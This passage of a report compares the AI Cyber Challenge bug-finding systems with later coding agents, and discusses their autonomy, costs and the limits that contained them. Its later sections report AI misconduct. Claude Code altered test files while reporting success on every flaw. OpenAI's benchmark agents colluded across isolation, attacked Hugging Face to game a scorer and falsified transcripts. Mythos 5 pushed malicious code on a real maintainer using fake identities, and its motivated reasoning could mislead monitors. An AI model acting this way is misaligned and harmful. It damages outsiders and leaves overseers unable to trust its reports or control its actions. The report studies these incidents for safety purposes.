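7. Model: It asks a debugging sub-agent whether the input reaches the function, and learns that the input lacks a properly encoded identifier.
8. Model: It revises the input until the program crashes.
9. Code: RoboDuck records the input and stops the agents.

The logged RoboDuck run took about 40 minutes and cost $4.25. Fuzzers had never found the bug, even after many hours on many cores. But this run was unusually successful, since RoboDuck noticed the bug in several runs and rarely managed to trigger it.

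An agent working on Apache Tika, a Java tool that extracts text from files, departed further from its instructions. Its task from RoboDuck was to make a zip file that would write outside the intended folder. Tika handled zip files safely, so after several failures the agent switched to the tar format and a different harness. The new file worked the first time. Under the tests of autonomy, this switch counts as setting its own subgoal, which Mechanical Phish could not do in 2016.

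Theori still limited how RoboDuck's agents could work. *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025), published by Theori, compares an agent's task to a maze in which every turn may lead to a dead end. If each turn had a 3 per cent chance of going wrong, an agent would get through 10 turns about 74 per cent of the time but through 50 only 22 per cent. Theori therefore split the work into shorter tasks, as Trail of Bits had. The agents browsed source code with narrow search tools instead of a general command shell, which could flood a model with irrelevant text. If a PoV agent kept failing, it was automatically instructed to propose three explanations and test each one. Some agents were also automatically instructed to finish once they had accumulated too much text.

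### Atlantis used both designs

Team Atlanta used both approaches. According to Zhang and colleagues, some of Atlantis's eight patching agents followed a coded workflow, some chose what to read and when to revise, and others divided the work among several models.

Code selected which agent ran and accepted the first patch that passed the checks. Each agent received a crash and returned a patch, so a rigid agent could replace a flexible one without changing the rest of the system. Drexler's idea of a bounded service allows for this because it restricts the task and the resources more than the method. Artiphishell also paired a fully agentic patcher with a simpler one that combined program analysis with a single model call, but it collected and ranked all the candidate patches.

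### Nine systems and five tests

The organisers set the overall goal for all nine systems in the table. For the 2025 systems, the table lists a time limit only if the designers set one shorter than the challenge deadline.

| System | Who set subgoals? | Who chose the next step? | What could it touch? | How long on one target? | What stopped it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | Designers | Search and patching rules | DARPA's interface | While the program was in play | The game's clock | Adaptive pipeline |
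| Mechanical Phish | Designers | Search rules and job priorities | DARPA's interface | While the program was in play | The game's clock | Adaptive pipeline |
| Atlantis | Designers; models in some parts | Code between parts, models inside some | Source code, debuggers, capped credits | 30 minutes per patch | A passing patch, a cap or the deadline | Mixture |
| Buttercup | Mostly designers | Mostly code | Code searches, test builds | Challenge deadline | A passing patch or the deadline | Pipeline with model steps |
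| RoboDuck | Models, within one suspected bug | Mostly models | Code searches, debugging and test tools | Challenge deadline | A crash, a passing patch or a forced finish | Agents inside a pipeline |
| FuzzingBrain | Designers | Mostly code | Its own scripts, the harness | 30 minutes per PoV strategy | A crash, or an attempt or time limit | Pipeline with model steps |
| Artiphishell | Designers; models in some parts | Code between parts, models inside some | Source code, debuggers | Challenge deadline | Coded checks or the deadline | Mixture |
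| BugBuster | Designers | Code, except in patching | Code searches, test builds | Challenge deadline | A passing patch or the deadline | Pipeline with model steps |
| Lacrosse | Designers | Code, except in patching | Code searches, test builds | Challenge deadline | A passing patch or the deadline | Pipeline with model steps |

These verdicts depend on the definition of "agent". If an agent is a language model that chooses its next tool call based on earlier results, all seven of the 2025 systems contained one, because each let a model search the code while writing patches. If models must choose most of the steps towards a result, RoboDuck qualifies, as do parts of Atlantis and Artiphishell, but Buttercup does not. If an agent must also choose its overall goal, its permissions and when to stop for good, no system qualifies. A definition that covers any program that chooses its next action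 based on earlier results would include both machines from 2016, as well as fuzzers.

Specialists also disagree about particular systems. Zhang and colleagues classify FuzzingBrain's patcher as a single agent, while a second study from 2026, which shares three authors with theirs, uses FuzzingBrain as its example of a fixed workflow.

### Well-divided problems or better models?

In the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Buttercup's lead designer, Michael Brown, argues for dividing the work. His team used models only for "small subproblems for which we have a lot of context" and checked the results with tools. Brown says a junior developer would probably make a mess of a whole application but can usually manage a bug fix. Even so, far more of Buttercup's patches worked than he had expected.

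Buttercup's team believed that a mid-priced model was enough if the problem was divided well. Trail of Bits' *DARPA AI Cyber Challenge* reports that Buttercup used only "non-reasoning" models, which answer without first working through a problem at length. Buttercup still spent $21,100 on models, nearly twice as much as RoboDuck, because it made so many requests. Trail of Bits counts more than 100,000, so each cost at most about 21 cents on average.

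Brown also thought that models were poor at writing inputs that crash a program, and left most of that work to fuzzers. That view now looks too pessimistic, since models in RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain wrote many such inputs. Brown adds that newer reasoning models break large problems into smaller ones by themselves. If they do this well, the breakdown that Trail of Bits wrote into code becomes less valuable.

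From the beginning, Theori had counted on AI models improving. It put them at the centre of its system, RoboDuck, partly because RoboDuck would then improve "for free" whenever the models did. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes Theori's team leader, Tyler Nighswander, as saying that RoboDuck "would still function" without its non-AI part.

The contest tested this claim only in part. Theori left Infer out of RoboDuck's work on Java, and RoboDuck still earned more points for Java PoVs than any other system, but it also ran fuzzers. The claim also cannot extend to the harnesses and sanitizers, because RoboDuck could have listed suspected bugs without them but not proved them.

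### Why the contest cannot separate the designs

RoboDuck beat Buttercup on Java by 106 points to 64, while Buttercup led on C by 156 to 104. The Java scores, which the crashes affected less, favour RoboDuck's more agentic design, but its autonomy may not explain the lead. FuzzingBrain's fixed loop earned almost as many points for Java PoVs as RoboDuck's agents did, so the models' knowledge of Java may have mattered more than their freedom to choose the next step.

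RoboDuck's accuracy penalty is also weak evidence against agents, because a stricter coded check for duplicates could probably have avoided much of it without restricting the agents. Crashes further complicate the comparison. Theori reports that its main failures in testing came from the supporting code, not the agents. Trail of Bits had similar trouble in its second rehearsal, when a filename-length problem stopped Buttercup after three challenges. Buttercup later solved every challenge from that round.

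Agents could work around some faults. In the FreeRDP run, a sub-agent returned no answer to several questions, and the PoV agent rephrased them until it got one. Theori found this both useful and frustrating, since an agent that succeeds despite a bug can hide the bug from its developers. No agent in either system was assigned to repair the infrastructure that failed.

### Four designs on the same Java bugs

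*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) removes the effect of crashes through a controlled experiment. It tested four designs on 19 Java flaws in six projects, all taken from the contest's delta scans. Every system received the source code, the change that introduced the flaw, a working PoV, the harness and the project's functional tests, and only had to write a patch that stopped the PoV and passed the tests.

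- The fixed workflow picks out suspicious functions, asks a model to rewrite them, and tests the result. After a failure it adds the error to the request and repeats the same steps.
- The single agent is one model that chooses among tools for searching, editing and testing.
- The multi-agent system has separate agents for finding context, diagnosis, strategy, writing, testing and reflecting on failures, much like Buttercup's patcher. Code limits which agent may follow which.
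- Claude Code, the general coding agent, can write and run its own commands and keeps its own list of things to do.

The researchers ran the first three designs with both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Code only with Sonnet. The table adds medians, calculated from their data, for successful repairs of the 17 flaws that at least two combinations of design and model fixed. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

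| Design | Model | Fixed, out of 19 | Median tokens | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | GPT-5 | 12 | 8,000 | 15 |
| Single agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 10,000 | 8 |
| Multi-agent | GPT-5 | 13 | 92,000 | 12 |
| Fixed workflow | Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 37,000 | 12 |
| Single agent | Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 95,000 | 9 |
| Multi-agent | Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 111,000 | 8 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 179,000 | 6 |

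The results of Xu and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the design and the number of repeated attempts matter more than the model. With GPT-5, the three designs' totals differed by at most one flaw, although the multi-agent system used about 11 times as many tokens as the fixed workflow. Changing the model made a larger difference, lowering the multi-agent system's total from 13 to 8.

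Claude Code's lead is the best evidence here for autonomy. Using the same model, it repaired seven flaws that the fixed workflow missed, and missed one that the workflow repaired. If the two designs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time, so chance remains a possible explanation. Claude Code is also a polished product that Anthropic built around its own models, while the researchers built their single-agent and multi-agent systems for the study. Its lead may be due as much to Anthropic's engineering as to its autonomy.

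Claude Code also reported success on all 19 flaws. When the researchers ran the full tests themselves, they found three cases where the patched program failed functional tests or Claude Code had altered the test files. Claude Code was the quickest design partly because the design didn't require it to check its work thoroughly.

One of the flaws Claude Code failed to fix was an infinite loop in ZooKeeper, a Java service that coordinates groups of servers. ZooKeeper counted the colons in a server's address, but after each one it searched again from the beginning, so it kept finding the same colon. Claude Code stopped after an inadequate first attempt. The multi-agent system on GPT-5 fixed the loop by starting each search after the previous colon, but needed 60 agent calls, 53 minutes and 586,000 tokens. The fixed workflow, also on GPT-5, repaired it in 12 minutes with fewer than 3,000 tokens.

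Flexible designs often worked like fixed pipelines. In eight of its 13 successful repairs with GPT-5, the multi-agent system went through its stages once, in order. It returned to an earlier stage only for the harder flaws. Flexibility also made token use less predictable. The single agent with Sonnet fixed most flaws with fewer than 100,000 tokens but used more than two million on each of two others.

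The designs failed on different flaws, which favours Atlantis's approach of combining them. Claude Code and the multi-agent system running on GPT-5 together fixed 18 of the 19 flaws. But every total in the study counts patches that passed automatic checks, so some of those patches may be wrong.

A general agent can cost less than a specialised one. In the laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code correctly fixed about as many flaws as Atlantis's MultiRetrieval, but cost about $120 in total, compared with $222. Both experiments supplied the PoV in advance, so they did not test finding and triggering a bug, the work in which RoboDuck's models had the most freedom.

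## How do later language-model agents that hunt for bugs compare?

General coding agents with newer models now find more of the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws than Atlantis, the winning system, when both get the same model, harness and budget. The agents choose most of their own steps, but people still run them inside a structure that limits where they look and checks what they report. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also use agents to look for flaws in software that is in everyday use, but there are no like-for-like figures comparing those searches with the contest systems.

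### The companies' agents

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, built an agent called Big Sleep that looks for unknown flaws in software. Google's *A summer of security* dates Big Sleep's first real-world find to November 2024, nine months before the contest's results. The flaw was a buffer overflow in SQLite, a widely used database engine.

In the summer of 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped find another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were about to use. Google's threat intelligence group had contributed information, which presumably narrowed the search. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to explain how the agent did it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the search the model directed. Google says a separate system, CodeMender,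 uses its Gemini models to repair flaws.

OpenAI announced the agent Aardvark in October 2025 and later developed it into Codex Security. The agent first writes a threat model from a customer's code, describing what the software must protect and from whom. It then checks the existing code and each new change against this model. When it finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated environment, and it proposes a patch for a person to review.

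Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, not a dedicated security system. In April 2026, Anthropic gave eleven other organisations access to it through Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). These organisations, which include Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use the model to search for bugs in their own software and other important code. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that about 150 more organisations later joined.

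Anthropic said that after one month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 serious flaws. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that independent security firms checked a large subset of these and judged 90.6 per cent of that subset real. Most of the findings remained unfixed. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted only 202 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger.

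### How one search worked

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic organised its own searches.

1. People choose a project and put it in an isolated container, where the agents can run it.
2. A ranking from 1 to 5 estimates how likely each file is to contain a vulnerability.
3. Many agents run in parallel, each concentrating on a different file.
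4. Each agent is a copy of Claude Code with Mythos as its model. Its instructions amount to a request to find a vulnerability. The agent reads code, forms a theory about what might be wrong and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code if necessary.
5. If the agent finds something, it writes a report with a PoV and the steps to reproduce the failure.
6. A final Mythos agent checks the report.

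In the fourth step, the model has more freedom than RoboDuck's PoV agents had in 2025 because it starts with a whole file instead of one suspected bug and can use a full set of programming tools.

The steps around it resemble parts of the contest systems. FuzzingBrain also ranked code by how likely it was to contain a flaw, and every finalist divided its work among parallel jobs. The biggest difference is that a second agent judges the report here, while the contest ran the harness to determine whether a PoV worked. Because the second agent runs on the same model as the first, it may repeat the first agent's mistakes. It has a PoV to run, though, which makes its job easier than judging a description alone.

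Parallel agents can also report the same flaw twice, for example if the mistake is in one file and the crash occurs in another. Comparing stack traces catches many duplicates, but a person or a model has to compare the reports for flaws that cause no crash. Independent human review is the slowest step in the process, according to Anthropic's ledger.

### The same model and budget for everyone

Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Augur*, made the closest comparison between a free agent and a contest system. They tested Claude Code, Atlantis and their own system, Code-Augur, on 39 flaws from the contest and 24 flaws maintainers had disclosed between February and April 2026. Each system had four hours, 12 processor cores and up to $100 of model credits per challenge, and had to prove its findings through a harness the researchers specified. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet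 4.6 as the model.

| System | Contest flaws | Recent flaws | Other bugs found | Average model cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32 of 39 | 10 of 24 | 38 | $16 |
| Atlantis | 25 of 39 | 9 of 22 | 31 | $74 |
| Code-Augur | 33 of 39 | 8 of 24 | 76 | $45 |

Fourteen of the contest flaws came from a demonstration challenge built on the web server nginx, and the other 25 came from the 2025 final. Claude Code found 23 of those 25 and Atlantis found 16. Those 25 flaws became public only in May 2026, so the models are fairly unlikely to have learned about them in training.

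Four of the seven flaws that make up the gap were among the five shadowsocks overflows that several finalists mistook for one bug, so Atlantis may have discarded some of them as duplicates.

Atlantis also had far less computing power than its designers had planned for. It got 48 core-hours per challenge, compared with about 18,000 for a full scan in the final, or about 380 for each of Wireshark's 47 harnesses if divided evenly. The version tested also lacked some of the original's parts. The result shows that a free agent does better on one modest machine, but Atlantis might do better with a large cluster.

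Claude Code's lead over Atlantis almost disappeared on the recent flaws. Atlantis could not run on two of the projects. Of the 22 flaws in the others, Claude Code found 10 and Atlantis found nine. The projects already undergo continuous fuzzing, so their remaining flaws may be harder to find than the ones the contest organisers planted.

This study also allows a rough comparison of cost. If each audit covered one of the 23 groups of contest challenges or one of the 13 versions of the other projects, Claude Code cost about $7 in model fees per distinct bug, Code-Augur $14 and Atlantis $39. These estimates leave out computing costs. Each crash at a new location is also counted as a separate bug, which probably makes all three figures too low.

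### Testing what the agent believes

Code-Augur found about as many of the known flaws as Claude Code did, and twice as many other flaws. Luo and colleagues built it to address a weakness of free agents. These agents test code they suspect but usually stop examining code once they decide it is safe, so nothing in the process corrects that decision if it is wrong.

When Code-Augur's agent judges a piece of code safe, it has to write its reason as a condition that the program checks while running. In the image example, it might assert that the title's length never exceeds 64 when the copy begins. A fuzzer then tries to break that condition. If the fuzzer succeeds, either the code has a real flaw or the agent misunderstood the program, and the agent has to work out which.

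These broken conditions led directly to 45 of the 117 bugs that Code-Augur found with Claude. Another 54 came from the agent's reading of the code, and 18 came from ordinary fuzzing. Some of the 45 might have been found anyway, but the difference from Claude Code is large enough to suggest that the extra step helped.

With this structure, a cheaper model also found more bugs than a more expensive one. Code-Augur found an average of 100 bugs across both sets with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about $2 per audit, while Claude Code found 80 with Sonnet. However, the researchers were testing their own system, and the other two ran with standard settings not tuned for this test.

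### Newer models on the contest's problems

The Georgia Tech researchers behind OSS-CRS, a framework hosted by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), have built a larger set of tests for it. OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* covers 304 flaws from the contest and the team's own collection. Each system had three trials per flaw, each limited to eight hours and $30 of model credits.

Claude Code, using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, found 244 of the flaws in at least one trial. A plain fuzzer found 80, 74 of which the agent also found. The researchers then ran the two together on the hardest flaws and found 12 of the 54 that both had missed. Some of those 12 may have been found only because of the extra attempts, since the agent's results varied a good deal between trials.

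Because of that variation, a project that runs an agent once and gets no reports may still have flaws that another run would find. The agent succeeded in 63 per cent of individual trials but found 80 per cent of the flaws at least once. The fuzzer's corresponding figures were 25 and 26 per cent.

The researchers also tested five combinations of coding agent and model on 51 flaws from the 2025 final. Each combination had to find each flaw and then repair it, and all five received the same instructions.

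| Agent and model | Found | Found and fixed | Average model cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 47 | 42 | $9.52 |
| Opencode, GLM-5.1 | 43 | 35 | $1.73 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | 29 | $1.55 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 28 | $1.15 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 16 | $0.91 |

Claude Code found twice as many flaws with Opus as with Haiku. Combinations of agent and model differed more in finding flaws than in fixing them, since even the weakest repaired 70 per cent of the flaws it found.

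The later agents' best result looks close to the seven finalists' combined total of 54 of 63 flaws found and 43 patched. But the later agents had an easier task. They had three separate attempts at each flaw and did not have to keep a large system running for six days. OSS-CRS also tells an agent which harness to use. Sheng and colleagues report that FuzzingBrain, which had to choose its own harnesses, used up its OpenAI credits in one rehearsal, largely on harnesses that could not reach the faulty code.

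The count of repairs may also be too high. The tests included extra PoVs designed to catch incomplete patches, but the results do not include a manual review of every patch. In the laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, more than a third of Claude Code's plausible patches failed such a review.

The FuzzingBrain team runs a public leaderboard that compares models by swapping them into its contest pipeline. It uses 36 challenges from the three practice rounds, 16 in C and 20 in Java. Each run uses a single model, which has an hour to write both the PoV and the patch. The system receives the right harness and a finished analysis of the program. PoVs and patches earn the same points as in the contest, but there is no bonus for speed.

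FuzzingBrain reports large differences between models, with some better at PoVs and others at patches. Its leaderboard is useful for choosing a model for that pipeline, but less so for judging what a model could do alone, because a pipeline designed for the models of 2025 may prevent a stronger model from using a better method.

### How the two kinds of system compare in use

After the contest, all seven teams published their code, but the systems depended on cloud services that no longer existed. Chin and colleagues moved the three bug finders in Atlantis to OSS-CRS, which took about one day, three days and more than four days. They then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects for up to 24 hours each, using 16 processor cores and no more than $50 of model credits per project. It found ten unknown bugs, three of them serious. By the time of the report, maintainers had fixed three of the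 ten, confirmed one and not yet replied about the other six.

| | Contest systems | Later agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One project or one change at a time | A file, a company's code or more than 1,000 projects |
| Harness | Required to prove a flaw | Not always required |
| Kinds of bug | Mostly crashes, hangs and errors that a sanitizer detects | These, and also mistakes in a program's logic |
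| False alarms | Very few among PoVs, because anyone can rerun them | 9.4 per cent of the Glasswing reports that outside firms checked |
| Reproducibility | Code and contest flaws are public | Companies withhold many details, and some models have restricted access |

The clearest practical difference is the need for a harness. OSS-CRS works only on projects that have at least one, and writing one can take a person considerable effort. Models can increasingly write harnesses too. FuzzingBrain's *LLM-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patching* reports that AI-generated harnesses exposed bugs in all 26 projects where the team tried them.

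Working without a harness also lets an agent report flaws that do not make a program fail. Anthropic found one such flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge security certificates. A program that accepts a forged certificate may keep running normally, so a sanitizer has nothing to detect. But confirming such a flaw requires someone to decide what the program should have done, which is one reason false alarms are harder to rule out.

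The 9.4 per cent figure cannot be fairly compared with any figure from the contest. The finalists lost accuracy points for bad PoVs and for faulty or redundant patches, while the outside firms judged only whether Anthropic's reports described real flaws.

Costs are even harder to compare. According to a contest slide published by Trail of Bits, $152 was the average cost of each successful PoV, patch, alert judgement or bundle. One repaired flaw could therefore count three times, and seven teams could each find it. For Atlantis on OSS-CRS, the spending limit implies at most $40 in model fees per new bug, but this excludes computing and the days of work needed to adapt the system. There is no comparable figure for Big Sleep, Aardvark or Glasswing.

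Secrecy makes the companies' results difficult to check. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier criticises Anthropic for withholding details and rejects the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws private, but doing so makes it hard for outsiders to judge how many were easy to find.

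Scores on CyberGym, a public benchmark, give Schneier some support. In each task, a system must produce an input that crashes a flawed program but not the repaired version. The security company TrendAI reports scores of 84.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.8 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, a successor to the Preview. But the benchmark measures only how well a system can trigger a flaw, while Glasswing's agents also had to find flaws and judge their severity.

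### Are hand-built pipelines still necessary?

These results could mean that stronger models are making hand-built pipelines unnecessary. Claude Code was not designed for bug hunting, yet it found more of the contest's flaws than Atlantis at less than a quarter of the model cost. Anthropic's instructions to Mythos were little more than a request to find a vulnerability. Switching from Haiku to Opus also improved results substantially, with everything else unchanged.

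The pipeline can also be seen as having moved outside the agent. A model may now handle most of the steps between reading the code and writing an input, but something else has to prepare the program, choose where to look, enforce the budget and check the result. Slides by Chin and colleagues show what they call "pure agentic" PoV generation as a loop in which the agent adds debugging messages, rebuilds the program and tries to crash it. OSS-CRS supplies the isolated workspace, the spending limit and the harness. The framework's public list has grown to 43 systems. Chin and colleagues classify 27 as finding bugs, eight as fixing them and the rest as doing supporting jobs such as sorting reports and writing harnesses.

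Results on CyberGym also favour this second reading. TrendAI's system, which combines language models with other tools, scored 97 per cent, and similar systems from Sangfor and Microsoft scored 93.2 and 91 per cent. All three did better than the models alone. TrendAI says that about 30 per cent of its PoVs involved no language model. However, the company is advertising a product, and the systems may have had different budgets.

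The first reading seems right about the detailed order of steps that teams such as Trail of Bits wrote into code in 2025, because a current model can often work out that order itself. None of these tests removed the outer structure, so the evidence doesn't cover it. Code-Augur suggests that some new structure is still worth adding, since it found 117 bugs to Claude Code's 80 with the same model. It lets the agent decide how to examine the code and uses the fuzzer to test the agent's conclusions.

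## What kept the contest systems within bounds, and what happened where limits failed?

In both contests, the organisers imposed the limits that did most to keep the systems within bounds. The people running a contest or test enforce outside limits, such as a closed network, so a fault in the system does not remove them. Built-in limits, such as a rule that ends a patching job after 30 minutes, are part of the system and work only if the designers' code works or, for a language model, if its training has the intended effect. In two security tests in July 2026, outside limits were absent or failed, and language-model agents acted against real organisations and people.

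### What the organisers enforced

| Contest | Outside limit | What it prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The referee ran every PoV | Direct attacks on a rival's computers, or attacks at times of a machine's own choosing |
| 2016 | Patches passed through one interface | Changes to anything except a machine's own copies of the programs in play |
| 2016 | The targets ran only on DECREE and had no file storage | Harm to ordinary computers |
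| 2025 | An isolated network reached only the contest interface, build files and approved models | Contact with real projects, other teams or the rest of the internet |
| 2025 | Each challenge had a deadline of 6 or 12 hours | Credit for late work |
| 2025 | Each team had fixed computing and model budgets | Unlimited spending |
| 2025 | Patches could not change harnesses or functional tests | Passing a check by altering it |

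PoVs from 2016 worked only on DECREE, but an input that used a zero-day to crash the 2025 contest's copy of curl might crash other copies too. The isolated network therefore mattered more in 2025. It let systems send zero-days only to the organisers, who then dealt with the maintainers.

Kim and colleagues describe the isolation as a way to keep the contest fair, and it also helped enforce the ban on comparing a challenge with its project's public version. Safety does not seem to have been the main reason for it. Zhang and colleagues report that the 2024 semifinal used a much tighter sandbox than the final. With only seven teams left to manage, the organisers let the finalists run their own cloud systems. They relaxed the limits as the systems became more capable, which suggests they weren't very worried about what the systems might do.

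The final tested some of these limits only lightly. For example, no team used up its budget. The deadline prevented late work from scoring, but RoboDuck's leftover jobs continued to run after it.

The 2016 machines were not completely separate either. Opponents could download Mayhem's patches, and its makers refrained from hiding an attack in them only because a rule forbade it. A filter for one program could also slow down a team's other programs. Team Shellphish say uncertainty about this slowdown kept all but two teams from using filters.

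### What the designers built in

The limits that designers built into their systems mostly protected the budget and the score. FuzzingBrain's loop gave each model five attempts, RoboDuck's agents had narrow search tools instead of a general command shell, and only one component of Mechanical Phish could communicate with DARPA's interface.

Atlantis had both external and internal limits on its use of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic allowed Team Atlanta about 1.05 million tokens a minute. Atlantis divided its use of the model among four modules, each with its own cap, but the caps Kim and colleagues report add up to 2.1 million. The caps made it harder for one module to crowd out the others, but only Anthropic's limit held down the total.

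Built-in limits failed several times during the contests. Lacrosse, for example, kept producing PoVs for a single flaw. These failures wasted resources or lost points, but the outside limits kept them from affecting anyone else.

Nobody has reported that a contest system tried to act outside its environment, but the 2025 logs are incomplete and might not show an attempt that the network blocked.

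### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for attack skills. Each agent had to use a specified vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified vulnerability did not allow a break-in.

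OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine what happened, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass their work anyway.

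About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They joined partly because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never put that check in place. Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

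At least three limits failed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The agents were not isolated from one another, the test did not stay within OpenAI, and nobody was monitoring it closely enough to step in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that outside researchers evaluated, which makes such records a less reliable safeguard.

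According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. An earlier series of incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems were outside their scope. They also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, so their counts are estimates.

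### Mythos 5 and an open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident the same month. It asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

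In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test, then created false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind.

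AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so this was not an escape from a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it normally did for such tests. It had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

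AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction, so it relied on their training in place of an external limit. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agents to believe they could not solve the task without breaking its rules. The mistake does not fully explain their behavior, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

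In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic described the episode as "a serious failure of alignment" (quoted in Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI replayed the attack in a simulation. To the summary of earlier work from which Mythos 5 continued its task, they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four pieces, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every replay, even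 with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning. It often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, based on evidence that did not support the claim. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants.

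Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked after answering that an attack would harm real people, though how often this happened depended on how the question was worded. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in these replays. That may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, so it might not show the same restraint in ordinary use.

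This kind of reasoning can also weaken monitoring. In an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute had already announced tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task's intended solution works.

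### What the contrast supports

People had written most of the contest systems' steps in advance, which may have helped keep the systems within bounds. But the systems also had narrower goals, weaker models and more restricted environments than the agents of 2026, so comparing the two groups cannot show how much this design contributed.

AISI's figures suggest that whether an agent stays within its task depends partly on the model. All seven models worked on the same type of task with open internet access. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, since some agents reused what an earlier one had left, but the difference is large. The 2025 finalists used models at least a year older than Mythos 5, and those models might have stayed within their tasks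 even with fewer restrictions.

The agents' environments probably mattered too. When RoboDuck's agent switched to a different file format and harness on Tika, the change was harmless because the agent was working on a test copy of the program. Mythos 5 also looked for another approach after its first attempts failed, but it had internet access. Although deceiving a maintainer is far more serious than changing a file format, the same persistence can do much more damage when an agent can reach people outside the test.

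The goals differed too. A contest system that could not find a flaw in one program lost some points and moved on to the next. Some challenges had no planted flaw, but a system could still do well overall. In both incidents, each agent had a single task, and some of those tasks were impossible or seemed to be.

Design probably helped keep the systems within bounds, since a model in FuzzingBrain's fixed loop had little opportunity to pursue tasks of its own. But much of this protection comes from narrow permissions and a firm stopping point, which an operator could also impose on an agent without a fixed loop.

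Dividing work into separate jobs was not enough to contain OpenAI's agents. Each had one task and was supposed to work alone, yet some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. These agents had more freedom than the services Drexler recommends, but the incident justifies his warning about unintended agent-like behaviour.

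Researchers could measure the effect of design by running the same model in a contest pipeline and as a free agent. They would give both the same impossible tasks and simulated internet, then count how often each went beyond its instructions. AISI's replays used simulated tools in a similar way, so researchers could run this test without putting outsiders at risk.

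## What work did people still do before and after the machines ran?

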